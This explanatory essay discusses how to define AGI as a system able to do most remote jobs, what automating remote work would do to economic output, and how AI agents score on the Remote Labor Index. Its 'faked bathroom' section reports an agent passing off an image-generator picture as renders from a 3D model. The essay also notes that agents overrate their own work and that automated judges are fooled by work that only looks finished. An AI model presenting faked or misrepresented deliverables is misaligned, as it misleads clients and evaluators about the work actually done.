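The most practical version is the "Turing-AGI Test", which the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional, and each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance, so developers can't tune their models to the test as they can to a benchmark.

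Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass, but one is too few. If judges drew remote jobs at random, a system that could do 90% of them would pass ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To show with 95% confidence that it could do at least 99% of remote jobs, a system would have to pass about 300 without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that it could do at least 95% would take about 60.

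### Which jobs count

Raising the required share of jobs from 90% to 99% can make the standard much harder to meet. If 900 of 1,000 remote workers answer customers' questions and the other 100 are spread evenly over 50 specialised occupations, an AI that can only answer customers' questions covers 90% of the workers. To cover 99%, it has to master another 45 occupations. It also matters whether we count workers or occupations, since the AI that covers 90% of the workers covers only one of the 51 occupations.

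Some people define AGI by "knowledge work" instead of remote work. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defined it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and another asked whether plumbing counts, given how much a plumber has to know. "Fully remote" is easier to apply, though it arguably includes people who steer robots from a distance.

The list of jobs also needs a date. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo explained that his forecast counted work as it was in 2023. Suppose AI masters 60 of the 100 remote jobs on that year's list, and employers stop hiring people for those 60 and create 20 new jobs that AI can't do. The AI scores 60% on the 2023 list but zero on a list of the jobs people still hold, and it could keep scoring zero while taking over one occupation after another. A fixed list avoids this problem, but it becomes less relevant with age, and developers could train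 AI to do well on it.

### The human rival and the price

Legg compares AI with a typical person, while Ng compares it with a skilled one. For any job that requires training, comparison with skilled people sets a much higher bar, as it does on the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed.

A loose comparison with human workers can greatly change the verdict on whether AGI has arrived. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, the writer Daniel Miessler (2026) defines AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and he thinks Anthropic's workplace product Claude Tag meets that definition. He argues that even basic office jobs involve dozens or hundreds of unpredictable small tasks a week, so doing one requires real generality. He may be right, but an AI that could replace an average worker might be unable to replace most specialists. Claude Tag could therefore meet his definition and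 still be far from able to do 99% of remote jobs.

Price can move the date by years. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* describes a human-level AI at $1,000 an hour as a laboratory curiosity and one at $1 an hour as profoundly transformative. It cites estimates, current when it appeared in 2023, that a dollar bought about 27% more computing each year and that algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months. At those rates, the cost would fall roughly tenfold every two years (1.27² × 2^(24/9)), so going from $1,000 to $1 would take about six years. Going from $1,000 to $50, the hourly cost of a professional, would take about two and a half. However, nobody knows the starting price. Among readers of the LessWrong debate, one estimate was $200 an hour and another was $15.

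Speed and price can partly compensate for each other. Reeves would exclude an AI that was both slower and more expensive than a person, but he would accept a slow one if it was cheap enough that it often made sense to use. Suppose an AI costs $5 an hour and needs four hours for a task that a $40-an-hour employee finishes in one. It would save $20 on a monthly report, but it would be too slow to help a customer waiting on the phone.

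### What the employer has to provide

Supervision can be a hidden cost. Suppose a $30-an-hour paralegal needs two hours of a lawyer's attention a week and an AI needs twenty. At $100 an hour, the extra eighteen hours cost $1,800, which is more than the paralegal's weekly wage of $1,200, so the AI would be more expensive even if it were free to run. A test that allowed unlimited human checking would leave out this cost. A stricter test would allow the AI only as much supervision as a person in the same job gets.

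The length of employment matters for similar reasons. An AI might run a company's payroll perfectly for a day but fail over a year, because in December it has to apply an exception that somebody agreed to in March. Ng's test lasts days and Aschenbrenner's agent works alone for weeks, so neither would necessarily reveal this problem.

It also matters who teaches the AI its job. A developer could spend months training a model on one insurer's claims before it starts work, or the insurer could give the model the same week of handover as a new claims handler and let it learn the rest from corrections. The second is much harder, and Legg considers current systems weak at learning new skills over an extended period. He points out that employers don't expect new staff to know everything when they arrive, but do expect them to learn.

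Reeves, like Metaculus, requires a single system. Five hundred specialised AIs could replace as many workers as one general system, because an employer who needs a bookkeeper doesn't care whether the same system could also edit films. A test that pooled the specialists' results would give them the same score as the general system. But the specialists would not cover a new occupation if one appeared.

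Kokotajlo's forecast, like the definition of digital AGI, was about capability, not adoption. A capability standard can be met without waiting for the slowest employers to adopt the technology, and *When We Forecast AGI* notes that many industries still used fax machines in 2023. But applying the standard requires evidence about a system that few people may have used. Reeves would accept an unreleased system, though not on its developer's word alone.

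### One full formulation

The formulation below is a synthesis. It combines choices from the versions above, and nobody named here has proposed it as a whole.

An AI system meets the remote-worker standard if it could fill at least 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023, counted by the number of people who held them, on these conditions:

1. It does each job for a year at least as well as a competent professional in that occupation.
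2. It meets the job's deadlines, and its total cost, including setup and human supervision, is no higher than the cost of employing the professional.
3. It gets the handover, training and feedback that a new remote colleague would get, and no more supervision.
4. The same system can do all the jobs. It may use specialised tools and learn from its work, but its developer doesn't rebuild it for each employer.
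5. Only its performance counts. It doesn't fail because a law reserves the work for people, because customers or colleagues would rather deal with a person, or because no employer has adopted it yet.

The 99% and the year 2023 keep the formulation comparable with the forecasts in the LessWrong debate. A year of work is long enough to include annual accounts, performance reviews and the consequences of early mistakes. But developers replace their leading models more than once a year, so in practice judges would have to infer a year's performance from shorter trials, and they could be wrong.

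### Hard cases

The last condition is hard to apply when preferences affect the work itself. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that psychiatrists don't need to do physical tasks but would still be very hard to replace with "a robot that says all the same things". If an online human therapist's clients recover better than an AI's, the AI might be a worse therapist, or its clients might be put off by knowing it is an AI.

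A discussion about Reeves's market suggests a way to find out. A reader objected that an honest AI would fail a Turing test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human. The reply was that the human participants could pretend to be AIs too, so the judges would have to look for missing abilities. Researchers running a therapy trial could likewise tell every client that the therapist might be an AI, without revealing which clients had a human. If both groups recovered equally well, the AI would have the skill and would meet the standard for this job. It might still help people less in ordinary use, where they would know it was an AI. If believing that another person is listening helps clients recover, many would be right to choose a human therapist even if a digital AGI existed.

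Suppose a court accepts a document only with a licensed lawyer's signature, so a lawyer reviews and signs a draft written by an AI. If the review takes ten minutes, as it would for a competent junior's draft, the AI has done the junior's job, and the signature is a legal restriction that the standard ignores. But if the lawyer has to spend five hours checking every citation because the AI sometimes invents them, the AI needs too much supervision and fails the standard. Aschenbrenner similarly said that regulation could slow the spread of AI in law and medicine without changing what the systems could do.

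A manager has to be trusted, and the standard has to distinguish two reasons a team might distrust an AI manager. The first is faults in its work, which count against it, such as having leaked salaries or being easy for an outsider to trick into approving payments. The second is that the team refuses to take direction from any AI, however good its record. Greg Brockman reported a milder reaction at OpenAI, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted in August. Staff there really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, even if they would happily do the same work for the coworker.

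Under the synthesis, the team's refusal in the second situation doesn't count against the AI, much as a team's refusal to work for women wouldn't show that a woman can't manage. This conclusion is less satisfying than the one about the lawyer, because winning cooperation is a large part of a manager's job. An AI isn't managing a team that ignores its plans, even if the plans are perfect. A fair trial would therefore need a team willing to give the AI the same chance as a new human manager, and such teams may be hard to find.

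A job can also change while AI is taking it over. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, points out in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that jobs consist of many tasks; his own as a professor includes teaching, research and annual reports. Suppose a translator spent half of 2023 on first drafts and half on revising them and dealing with clients. Once AI writes the drafts, she takes on twice as many clients and drafts nothing. Under the synthesis, her job doesn't count as covered, because the AI can do only half of her 2023 work. The job would count if a later system could also revise and deal with clients, even if by then she was fully employed in work that didn't exist in 2023.

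Conversely, a labour market could lose most of its remote workers before any system met the standard. Legg suggested that a team of 100 software engineers might shrink to 20 who use advanced AI. Eighty people would have lost their jobs, but if the other 20 still did something essential that the AI couldn't, the AI couldn't do even one engineer's whole job unaided.

### Does it measure intelligence?

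One objection to the standard is that it measures the labour market rather than intelligence. Miessler (2026), in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, separates "soft" AGI, which imitates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers, from "hard" AGI, which actually has human-level general learning. He admits hard AGI is the more interesting scientific question, but he prefers the soft definition because he cares more about people than about computer science, and employers who want to cut their wage bill won't care which kind they buy.

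This explains why the standard is useful, but it doesn't show that the standard measures intelligence. The price condition clearly doesn't, because an AI that costs $5 an hour passes it against a bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour and fails it against one who earns $3, although the AI is equally intelligent in both cases. A test of intelligence should therefore leave out the price.

Without the price condition, the objection is weaker. A narrow product could meet a profit-based definition of AGI, but it's hard to see how a narrow system could handle bookkeeping, customer complaints, contract law and film editing. Developers could still drill a system on every job on the list, and it might then have plenty of skill but little of the learning ability that Chollet considers intelligence. Requiring the system to learn from an ordinary handover makes this less likely, and judges could add a few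 invented occupations to check.

### Is there a line to cross?

The other main objection is that the standard has no sharp threshold. In *Winter Garden*, the novelist Robin Sloan takes this view of AGI in general. He argues that AGI is already here but that we'll never know exactly when it arrived, and that many definitions rely on disputed words such as "valuable", "work" and "human". *When We Forecast AGI* argues that cost, quality, independence and reliability improve at different rates and differ from job to job. It therefore recommends forecasting the whole rollout, which it expects to take years and probably decades.

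The 99% threshold is arbitrary, however precisely it is worded. Nothing special happens to a system between 98.9% and 99% of jobs, and a trial with a few hundred jobs couldn't detect the difference. Forecasters still need a fixed threshold to find out who was right, just as the age of majority, which is also arbitrary, lets people agree on who can vote. For most other purposes, publishing the share of jobs that AI could fill each year would be more informative.

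How much the vagueness matters depends on how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo guessed that AI would become able to do 99% of remote tasks and 99% of all tasks, including physical ones, in the same year and possibly the same month. If he is right, a system that met the strictest version of the standard would soon follow one that met a loose version, so the choice of version would hardly matter. If the rollout takes decades, two people could agree on every fact about AI and still give dates for digital AGI that are ten years apart, because one would accept 90% of jobs with a human checking the work and the other would require 99% with no human checking.

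## How much work is remote, and what automating it would do

A digital AGI could do the full range of work that people do at a computer. How broadly it would affect the economy depends on how much of the world's work can be done that way, and on how much more an economy can produce when only that work becomes cheap.

### Counting remote work

The best-known count dates from the first months of the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified nearly 1,000 occupations using O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They ruled out an occupation as remote work if it met any of fifteen criteria, such as workers typically spending most of their time on their feet, workers hardly using email, or handling objects or dealing directly with the public being very important. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US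 jobs and, because those jobs pay better than average, about 46% of wages.

Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because their rules exclude only jobs with clear obstacles to working from home. The rules classify 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible when schools were teaching online. Reclassifying teachers as unable to do so would lower the total by about six percentage points. The rules also classify childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to, but Dingel and Neiman judged both the other way when they rated occupations by hand.

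Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, used the same database but counted tasks. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. GPT-4o labelled about 34% of tasks remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three labelled remote.

The 34% and 13% figures are compatible because most occupations mix remote and non-remote tasks. If remote tasks were distributed at random, fewer than 1% of occupations would have five remote tasks out of five (0.34⁵ ≈ 0.005). Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but not enough to make many occupations fully remote.

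The gap between 13% and 37% comes partly from the tests. An office manager who works mostly by email but also shows new staff round the building might count as remote under Dingel and Neiman's rules, but Barnett's test excludes an occupation if even one of its top five tasks is in-person. Dingel and Neiman also weighted occupations by the number of people in them, while Barnett's figure is a share of occupations. Barnett suspects, too, that the pandemic lowered the standard for what counts as doing a job remotely. For example, a doctor can see patients by video, but it may not be the same service.

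The labels are another source of error. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three recent AI models rated how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. The models' average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and they disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. Barnett asked an easier question, but he relied on a single model, and whether the answer is 13% or 37% depends on the mixed jobs.

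All of these figures are below half, so a digital AGI would not outperform people at "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's Charter, whether one counts American jobs or American wages. In other countries, it would usually cover a smaller share of work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do more than 40% of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

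A remote-only system could take over some of the work in every industry, but it couldn't run a building site or a farm without people. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 76% of jobs in finance from home, compared with 22% in manufacturing, 19% in construction and 8% in agriculture.

### The elasticity of substitution

Automating a third of the work could raise output by much less than a third or by many times that. Barnett gives two historical examples. Agriculture once made up most of the economy in many countries. As machines made farming more productive, its share shrank, because people who have enough to eat don't want ten times as much food. In the United States it is now 1–2% of GDP. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy.

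The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to non-remote work, and employers respond by raising the ratio of remote to non-remote work by 2%, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and an input's share of income shrinks as it gets cheaper, as happened to farming. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and the cheaper input's share grows.

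The elasticity is low for a removal firm, because perfect scheduling and bookkeeping would save it some money but couldn't replace the work of carrying furniture. It is higher in banking, where an app can replace many visits to a branch.

Barnett puts the elasticity into a standard formula for an economy's output, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r), where elasticity = 1/(1 − r)

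Y is output, A is the general level of technology, R is remote labour and N is non-remote labour. The parameter a sets the weight of remote work, and r sets how easily the two kinds of labour can replace each other.

To work an example, set R, N and A to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1, and let a = 0.34. Now suppose that AI multiplies remote labour by 100. Of every 100 workers, 34 used to do remote work and 66 did not. If half of the 34 find non-remote jobs, the 66 become 83, and N rises by a factor of 83/66, or 1.26. The rest is arithmetic:

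| Step | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 − 1/elasticity | −1 | 0.9 |
| Remote term: 0.34 × 100^r | 0.0034 | 21.45 |
| Non-remote term: 0.66 × 1.26^r | 0.5238 | 0.81 |
| Sum of the two terms | 0.5272 | 22.26 |
| Output: sum^(1/r) | **about 1.9** | **about 31** |

Only the elasticity differs between the columns, and it determines whether the same number of the same AI systems roughly doubles output or multiplies it by 31.

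At an elasticity of 0.5, extra AI soon stops raising output. Multiplying remote labour by 1,000 instead of 100 leaves output at about 1.9 times its original level, because non-remote work is already the limit. Much of the gain comes from displaced workers moving into non-remote jobs. If none of them did, output would rise only to about 1.5 times its original level.

At an elasticity of 10, a thousandfold increase in remote labour would multiply output by about 300. This result is hard to take literally because the formula has no separate term for buildings, machinery or raw materials, and an economy producing 300 times as much would need far more of all three.

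Barnett considers the low case unrealistically conservative. He thinks fully automating remote work would very likely more than double US GDP and would probably increase it tenfold. Spread over a decade, a doubling means growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold increase more than 25%.

### Barnett's evidence for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence is the sudden move to home working in 2020. About a third of American workers started working remotely, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, output should have fallen much further. Fitting the production function to US data gave him an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

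But most of the people who went home kept doing the same tasks. An accountant's work counts as remote work whether she does it in an office or at her kitchen table. The pandemic therefore didn't show that more remote work could make up for less of the work that N stands for in the formula, such as plumbing and nursing.

Other studies of home working also don't measure whether desk work can replace manual work. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen estimate that output in six rich countries fell by about 13% in the pandemic and would have fallen by about 23% if firms had been able to use only their workplaces. They put the elasticity of substitution between home and workplace tasks above 1. In *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences* (2021), Davis, Ghent and Gregory put the elasticity between working at home and working at the office at about 5. Both results suggest that home offices are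 good replacements for ordinary ones.

Barnett anticipates a version of this objection, that the economy may have coped because most of its tasks were already suitable for remote work. He replies that his conclusion would still stand, because a larger remote share means more work for AI to take over. The effect would indeed be large, but the distinction matters more than he allows. If the remote share is 60% and the elasticity is 0.5, the calculation above gives an increase of about 4.3 times, which is enormous by historical standards but still far below 31.

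His second line of evidence is research on skilled and unskilled workers, whom he treats as rough stand-ins for remote and non-remote ones. He cites a review of 682 published estimates that points to an elasticity of about 4 after correcting for publication bias. The journal version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2. But an earlier working paper by the same team, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, corrected a similar set of estimates and got 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. In the worked example, an elasticity of 4 multiplies output by 26, while 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by between 2.3 and 4.5. Because the same team's estimate moved from below 1 to above it when they changed their corrections, this literature is weak evidence that the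 elasticity exceeds 1.

Skill level is also only a rough proxy for whether a job can be done remotely. A surgeon is highly skilled but has to be in the operating theatre, while a call-centre worker may have no degree and work entirely from home.

### The case for a bottleneck

Several economists expect the work that AI can't do to hold back the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. They consider an extreme case in which AI does every task a remote worker could do, with infinite productivity. They assume this work accounts for half of all pay, and so about a third of GDP.

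Their calculation uses the same kind of formula as Barnett's. When the elasticity is below 1 and R becomes infinite, the remote term shrinks to zero and leaves

output gain = [1/(1 − s)]^(elasticity/(1 − elasticity))

where s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated work. With s = 1/3 and their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI would raise GDP by 18%. The table sets their results beside the worked example, in which AI is finite but half of the displaced workers move.

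| Elasticity | Worked example (100 times the remote labour, half of displaced workers move) | Jones and Tonetti (infinite AI, nobody moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 5.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 17 | no limit |
| 4 | 26 | no limit |
| 10 | 31 | no limit |

Most of the change in the middle column occurs between elasticities of 0.5 and 2. Barnett's conclusion depends heavily on whether the true elasticity is above or below 1, but hardly at all on whether it is 4 or 10.

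Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for assuming a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. First, most studies find that the elasticity between machines and labour is below 1, and a review of them puts the mean at 0.3. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than the elasticity between machines and labour. Second, a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even as it became more abundant, as a low elasticity would predict.

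This evidence is also indirect, because it measures how easily a factory can replace workers with machines, not how easily video consultations can replace clinic visits. Computers also spent those decades getting better at a limited set of tasks. A digital AGI would first take over many new tasks, which in Jones and Tonetti's model raises the share of income going to machines. That share falls only as the machines improve at tasks they already do.

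Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy in which one part produces "intelligence", meaning anything people can do virtually, and the other acts on the physical world. They classify surgery and classroom teaching as physical, however much thought these take. Better teaching materials help a school only up to a point, because someone still has to manage the classroom. Past that point, more intelligence adds almost nothing, a limit they call saturation.

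In this model, displaced workers move into physical work. In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first because the economy is more productive, then fall as most people compete for the remaining work. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, however, wages rise throughout the automation phase before levelling off.

Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, wrote the paper partly to find out why their fields disagree. They conclude that economists who expect mild effects treat physical and virtual work as complements, while AI researchers who expect explosive growth treat them as substitutes. They don't settle which assumption is right, and their baseline takes its elasticity from a study of machines and labour in manufacturing. They also note that the gains from chatbots so far are small, such as time savings of about 3% among Danish users, which is consistent with saturation.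 But small gains are equally consistent with chatbots not yet being able to do whole jobs.

Nobody has measured the elasticity the argument needs. For the first few years after digital AGI, a value below 1 seems more likely, because buildings, equipment and habits would still suit the old division of labour. A gain over that period of between a fifth and a few times current output is easier to defend than a thirtyfold one.

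Over a longer period the elasticity could rise. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, also uses a single constant for how well AI and human work substitute for each other, but its documentation notes that the real pattern is probably more complex and likely to change over time. Kording and Marinescu point out that technology can turn physical tasks into virtual ones. When a bank closes a branch because its customers use an app, for example, some non-remote work becomes remote. But rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night still have to be done in person, and both are among the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, their model with an elasticity of 0.3 would cap the gain from infinitely automating everything else at about 3.6 times.

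Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit output, so the large gains will be delayed. The length of the delay depends on how soon robots can do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates a case in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92, with workers receiving roughly half of all income in between. Those dates depend on assumed numbers, including growth in computing power of only 22% a year, so they aren't a forecast.

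The delay would also create a strong incentive to automate non-remote work. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, non-remote work's share of income rises from 66% to more than 99%. A robot that could do a plumber's job would be worth far more in that economy than today.

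## How AI agents score on paid remote projects

The estimates of a remote-only AI's economic effects assume that it can do every remote job. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much remote work AI agents can do. Researchers gave agents complete freelance projects that professionals had already finished, then asked human judges whether a client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and on a reported 41.3% in November 2026. Scores on other tests of "real work" are very different, sometimes even for the same model, so it matters what each test measures.

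### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The freelancers had done 89 previous jobs on the site on average. They sold the researchers samples of their past work, usually for much less than the original fee. The researchers then cut an initial 550 projects to 240. A few dozen of the projects came from other sources, such as digital work that the researchers found online and got permission to use.

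Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals also reported their hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The largest categories include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

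The test of an agent goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the brief and the files, along with an instruction not to ask questions.
2. It works alone until it submits its deliverable or runs out of time or money.
3. Three trained judges separately compare the deliverable with the professional's, taking up to about 20 minutes each.
4. Each judge decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority verdict stands.

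The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They also told the judges not to penalize the AI's work for small flaws that the professional's version shared.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers got better evidence from audits. They rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted, and they found no wrongly rejected work when they re-judged a random sample covering 50 projects. A sample of 50 still can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up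 to 5.8%, which is more than the best agent's score at the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to disagree more as AI work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

Human freelancers would probably score below 100% too. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce work a client liked less than the original, and the freelancers may have offered the researchers their better work.

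### The work it leaves out

Upwork divides its jobs into 64 categories, and the index covers 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a body, such as local photography, and work that depends on clients or teammates, such as tutoring and project management. They also left out open-ended contractor roles and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They excluded most legal work because it contains personal information, and desktop software because the judges' web-based viewer couldn't run it.

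These exclusions probably make AI look better than it would on remote work as a whole, because they remove most of what a job involves beyond delivering a finished project. Excluding content writing has the opposite effect. The researchers left it out because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have taught the researchers little. The automation rate therefore can't be read as a share of all remote work, and no simple correction would make it one.

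A small job counts as much toward the score as a $10,000 one, so the score doesn't measure the share of fees an agent earns. In October 2025 the leading agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the fees ($1,720 of $143,991).

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The record has risen quickly. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

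| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (reported) | 99 |

Some accounts give a slightly higher figure for July. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, the score that the Center for AI Safety published first. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The 16.1% score corresponds to 35 successes in those 218. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, later listed 15.8%, which suggests that Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of all 240 projects, including three of the remaining 22.

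Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the November figure of 41.3%. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reports the same figure from the 10 November leaderboard in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%.

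With only 240 projects, small differences in score may be due to chance. Opus 5.5, for example, beat Astra by one project. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and its lead is too large to be due to chance.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety also claimed that the score is doubling every three months. This fits the past year, but a percentage above 40 can double at most once more.

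### How much of the rise is due to better models?

The agents tested in July 2026 had more time, higher spending limits and much better equipment than those tested in 2025. The earlier agents could spend at most $30 on a project and spent $2.34 on average, and one of the main scaffolds had a default time limit of an hour. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each of the newer agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one. Each could spend up to $50 on a project, except Fable 5, which could spend up to $150 because its tokens cost more.

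The Center also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a separate AI agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

The Center for AI Safety says in its write-up that the critic improved results, but doesn't say by how much or report a new run of any older model with the new equipment. The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore combines the effects of better models and better conditions. Conditions alone can make a difference. In 2025 GPT-5 completed four projects using a command line and two using a desktop with mouse and keyboard, though these numbers are too small to measure the size of the difference.

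Comparing models within the July round avoids most of this problem. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Its budget was three times theirs, but most of its lead was probably due to the model itself, because the Center set the budgets so that few projects would hit the limit.

The increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain because Anthropic's product page doesn't give the budget or scaffold behind the 41.3%. Fable 5.2's tokens are 20% cheaper, so the same budget would buy 25% more, but that seems too small an increase to more than double the score.

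A likelier explanation is that Fable 5.2 improved most at the kinds of work the index contains. It scored 75 on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 49 for the best earlier Claude model, according to the blogger Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But on several tests of office work, it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 or behind it. If this explanation is right, the November jump is stronger evidence of progress in design work than in bookkeeping.

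The larger budgets also matter because digital AGI has to cost no more than the people it could replace, and the limit of $150 per attempt is not far below the $200 median cost of a project done by a person. If every attempt cost $150 and 15.8% of the results were usable, a client would pay about $950 for each usable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer's. At a success rate of 41.3%, the client would pay about $360. These are upper estimates of the AI's costs because many attempts cost less than the limit, but they leave out the wages of whoever checks which results are usable. The index's own measure of savings leaves out the money spent on projects where the AI failed.

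### A faked bathroom

In one project, a client supplied a scanned land-registry plan of a home, site photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the bathroom and produce the renders from it.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen, untextured mass that the client couldn't have used to view the room from another angle or check that the bath would fit. Of the three new systems, Fable 5 made the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that even these weren't acceptable as finished work.

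Fable 5 also came close on a job to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. Its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded shape that a professional jeweller wouldn't have delivered.

These faults are subtler than those judges found in 2025, when 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, report writing, data collection and simple interactive charts, where an agent could do most of the work by writing text or code or generating an image.

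### Why automated judges overrated the new models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. Using four older models' work, the Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3%, as the human judges had. It then tested the judge on two models not used in the adjustment.

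| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Anyone who relied on the automated judge would have thought that GPT-5.5 could do 43 of the projects, when people accepted only 15.

The bathroom project helps to explain the error. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and inspect it. Today's agents are still poor at operating such software, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the AI workers it assesses. It also seems most easily misled by models that are good at making work look finished, which would explain why the error grew with newer models. Automated scores could therefore exaggerate progress even if the judge never changed.

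The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). It could therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but not estimate how much work either could take over. OpenAI found a smaller problem with the automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for the experts.

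### Longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This assumption holds reasonably well for software. The Center for AI Safety checked whether it also holds for the index by grouping the projects by how long they had taken the professionals. The success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

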